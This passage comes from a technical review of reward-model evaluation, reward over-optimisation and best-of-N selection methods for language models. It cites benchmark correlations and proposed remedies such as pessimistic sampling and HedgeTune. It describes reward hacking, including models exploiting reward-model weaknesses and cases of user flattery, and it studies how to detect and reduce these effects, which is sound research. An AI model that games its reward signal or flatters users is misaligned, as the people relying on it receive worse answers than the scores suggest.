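| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
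| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The best of the trained models scored 38 points above the original, which on the usual Elo scale means people would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models gave no improvement, including an earlier version of the Skywork model that Lee and colleagues adapted. Frick also led the development of the Athene models, but voters didn't know which model had written which answer.

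The correlation between the two columns of figures is about 0.60. It drops to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, so it depends heavily on a single reward model.

Accuracy on 16,038 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena was a better predictor. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark that Frick and colleagues built from all this material, reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any category during training.

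Some measures that sound more relevant were worse predictors of the results after DPO. For example, each reward model's scores can be used to rank the 20 chatbots that wrote the answers in the human-labelled pairs. How closely that ranking matched people's ranking had almost no correlation with the results after DPO. A reward model can rank chatbots correctly overall and still be poor at picking the better of two answers.

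RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The researchers had picked popular models with high RewardBench scores, which left little variation for the benchmark to explain, so the correlation doesn't mean that a higher score makes a reward model worse. The result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that gains above about 80 on RewardBench brought no consistent improvement elsewhere.

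These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine reward models. For a correlation of 0.77, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared 12 measures in 12 domains using the same nine results, so some high correlations would have appeared by luck. PPE's advantage over RewardBench needs to be confirmed on other reward models.

Malik and colleagues report that scores on *RewardBench 2* correlate strongly with the results of best-of-N. They checked the benchmark's prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models, so shared prompts are unlikely to explain the correlation. For reinforcement learning, they found the scores helpful but not sufficient. Performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the language model come from different model families, even if the reward model scores high.

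The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses. This is best-of-4 with known answers, so the benchmark is close to measuring what best-of-N requires. Best-of-N also makes any response at most N times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and it changes the language model step by step, so the reward model has to score text that looks less and less like the benchmark responses. Using a reward model from the same family as the language model may help because it is then better suited from the start to the language model's writing.

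### Reward over-optimisation

A hypothetical example shows how a more accurate reward model can pick worse answers. Suppose a language model's ordinary responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, but once in 500 attempts it writes a worthless response with a true reward of 0. Reward model A scores every ordinary response correctly but gives the worthless one 1.1, higher than any other response. Reward model B gives the worthless response a low score. It ranks the better half of all responses perfectly and places them above the worse half, which it orders at random.

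On random pairs of responses, A has a preference accuracy of 99.6% and B about 87%. The table shows what happens when each picks from N candidates:

| N | Chance that a worthless response is among them | Average score from A | Average true reward, A | Average true reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 22 | 4% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
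| 100 | 18% | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 1.09 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

With two candidates, A picks slightly better answers than B. The true reward of A's picks peaks at 22 candidates. With 1,000, A picks the worthless response 86% of the time, although its average score is higher than with fewer candidates. This mistake barely lowers A's preference accuracy because the worthless response appears in so few pairs. B makes many mistakes, but they do no harm once the candidates include a response from the better half.

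A few labels would probably not reveal that a head overrates the worthless response. Ten adaptation examples contain 20 responses, and the worthless one would be among them only 4% of the time, so HyRe would rarely reduce that head's weight.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which an automatic judge overrates a set of rare bad outputs. Experts label some outputs to correct the judge before it is used to train a language model. Suppose 100 bad outputs together make up 1% of what the model writes, and each label corrects the judge only on that one output. Labelling 7,000 normally sampled outputs would miss about half of the bad ones. The paper's method, envelope sampling, instead takes outputs from a model already optimised against the flawed judge, and gives extra weight to the less likely ones. If that optimisation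 is strong enough, about 1,500 labels cover all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, envelope sampling reduced over-optimisation, while correcting the judge with normally sampled outputs left it in place.

The standard curves for over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality at every stage would have taken too many human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the pairs on which they trained other reward models. They then optimised against those models, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows

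R(d) = d ( a − b log d )

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and falls back to zero when the divergence reaches 55. The constants depend on the size of the reward model and on its training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a September 2026 paper, points out that the original study found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

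DPO can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

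### Is best-of-N the best way to choose?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can achieve a lower expected true reward than another selection method using the same reward model. They assume that rewards lie in a fixed range and that the reward model's scores are close to the true rewards on the reference model's responses, with a mean squared error of ε².

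Their bounds compare best-of-N with a target system that gives better answers. A quantity C measures how far the target is from the reference model. If the target always returns one response that the reference model writes 10% of the time, C is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, best-of-N's expected reward falls short of the target's by at most

C log(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²)

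The first term shrinks as N grows, because good responses become more likely to appear among the candidates. The second term grows, because overrated responses also become more likely to appear. For reward model A in the example, ε² is only 0.0024, but the second term rises from 0.07 with two candidates to 1.6 with 1,000.

With the best choice of N, best-of-N has a worst-case shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N can match the best possible rate if the target never makes any response much more likely than the reference model does. Tasks with only right and wrong answers usually meet this condition, since the ideal system can spread its answers over all the correct ones.

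The paper's own method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each response a weight of

max( 0, (score − λ)/β )

and sets λ so that the weights average 1. It accepts or rejects candidates at random according to these weights. The tilted distribution's weights grow exponentially with the score, whereas these grow only linearly, which limits how much a rare overrated response can gain. With reward model A and β at 0.02, the method would return the worthless response 3% of the time and achieve an average true reward of 0.91. Once N is large enough to approximate the weights well, further candidates don't reduce this.

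Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-N using 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer on two mathematics tests:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
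| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The reward model matters much more here than the selection method. With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, best-of-N lowers accuracy on GSM8K, but the two best reward models bring large gains even with thousands of candidates. Many of the differences between the methods are within the margins of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N.

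*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a different conclusion by measuring success by win rate. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper's result, which concerns a different goal. The later paper assumes only that the reward model orders most pairs correctly. Its error measure, ε_pw, is the share of random pairs of the reference model's responses that the reward model ranks wrongly. Without ties, this is 1 minus the preference accuracy on those pairs.

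The paper bounds how far best-of-N's win rate falls short of a target system's. One part of the bound, Nε_pw log(1/ε_pw), represents over-optimisation. The other accounts for the target's behaviour that is too rare in the reference model for N candidates to reproduce. The paper also proves that any method that draws and scores responses must, in some cases, do as badly as best-of-N with a well-chosen N, apart from constants and the logarithm. This second proof assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is only approximately true of long texts.

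Win rate and expected reward differ most as goals when a few responses are far better than the rest. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a reward of 100 and the others have rewards between 0 and 1. A system that always returns the best of the ordinary responses wins about 99.9% of comparisons with the reference model, but its expected reward is 1 instead of 100. Proofs that best-of-N is suboptimal for expected reward depend on rare responses of this kind, which hardly affect the win rate. Expected reward is the better goal when an exceptional answer is worth much more than a good one, as in a search for a new drug. Win rate is the more natural goal for everyday chat, where developers usually know only which of two answers people prefer.

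One step of the proof gives a simple guarantee that links preference accuracy to answer quality. If the reward model gives no ties, best-of-N's true win rate against the reference model is at least

N/(N + 1) − N ε_pw

For reward model A with 22 candidates, the guaranteed win rate is 87%, and the actual win rate is about 92%. But at an accuracy of 90%, the guarantee for two candidates is only 47%, which is worse than not selecting at all. If the errors were spread evenly over all pairs, the win rate would be 63%. The reward models in PPE's correctness tests were right on 56% to 69% of pairs, and the guarantee isn't useful at those accuracies. Whether best-of-N helps then depends on which pairs the reward model gets wrong, which preference accuracy doesn't measure.

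Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as N grows. The system draws N responses and returns one at random from the top 1/M by score. With 1,000 candidates and M = 20, it picks from the top 50. In the example with reward model A, about two of those 50 would be worthless, so the system would return a worthless response about 4% of the time, compared with 86% for ordinary best-of-1,000. The average true reward would be 0.94, slightly better than best-of-22.

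The paper describes this as eliminating reward hacking, another name for over-optimisation, but more precisely, the guarantee no longer worsens as N increases. The system can still return overrated responses, and the original problem returns if a developer sets M too high. The paper also proves that the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues can have a much larger shortfall in win rate than its own method, even with the best β.

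### Choosing how strongly to select

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Their remedy, hedging, is to stop strengthening selection when the true reward peaks.

The paper proves that, for best-of-N and some similar methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem therefore allows the true reward to keep rising, as it does with reward model B, even though the paper calls over-optimisation inevitable. It also means that a developer who finds a peak doesn't have to look for a higher one elsewhere.

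Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of responses with both a reward score and a true reward. It converts each score into a percentile u between 0 and 1. For best-of-N, it then solves

∫ r_true(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

where r_true(u) is the average true reward of responses at percentile u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Applied to reward model A, this gives N = 22. For soft best-of-N, the algorithm keeps N fixed and adjusts the temperature instead.

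The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of candidates for each query, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Because μ can be any positive number, a developer can set the average number of candidates to any value above one. With μ at 0.5, Best-of-Poisson draws 1.5 candidates on average, and its answers have an average score percentile of 57%, compared with 50% for a single answer and 67% for best-of-2. If score percentiles are uniform, it also stays very close to the tilted distribution. At the same expected score, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 higher than the tilted distribution's.

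Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the reward model wrong only for the 5% of responses with the highest scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, and in some cases a quarter of those labels were wrong. Tuning the temperature again avoided the decline in true reward. When a reward model was misleading at every level of selection, the best setting was to ignore it.

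HedgeTune needs true rewards for a sample of responses. These could come from a stronger language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every query. But if the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward model used to select responses, HedgeTune will set the selection strength too high.

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) chooses N from ordinary usage records, which need only one answer with a known outcome for each prompt. The method draws extra answers to the same prompts and calculates the share, F, that score lower than the recorded one. Best-of-N would return the recorded answer about N × F^(N−1) times as often as the reference model does, and this ratio is the answer's weight. An answer that scores higher than 90% of the others gets a weight of 1.8 for N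 = 2, 2.4 for N = 22 and 0.003 for N = 100. Averaging the recorded outcomes with these weights estimates how well best-of-N would have done, without running it on real users. The full method also uses predicted outcomes to reduce noise, and the weights correct for errors in those predictions.

Picking the N with the highest estimate could be harmful if that estimate is noisy, so the paper's Safe Improvement rule uses a lower confidence limit for each N's gain over a single answer, adjusted for comparing many values of N. It picks the N with the highest limit, or a single answer if no limit is above zero. With enough data, the probability that the chosen setting is at least as good as a single answer is close to or above the confidence level the developer sets, such as 95%.

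Three language models each answered 1,319 GSM8K questions 512 times. When the OASST reward model picked the answers, the average score it gave them kept rising with the number of candidates, but accuracy peaked and then fell for all three models. With the strongest model, Qwen3.5-4B, always using 256 candidates often did worse than using a single answer. Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate.

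When Schweisthal and colleagues calculated the benefit of selection from a reward model's predictions alone, the estimates were biased, even though the model ranked answers well. Estimating the benefit therefore requires real outcomes, and many of them when N is large. In a simulation, the 95% confidence interval for the average reward was 0.05 wide at N = 8 and 0.46 wide at N = 256. With few recorded outcomes, Safe Improvement will tend to choose a small N or a single answer, even when more candidates would help.
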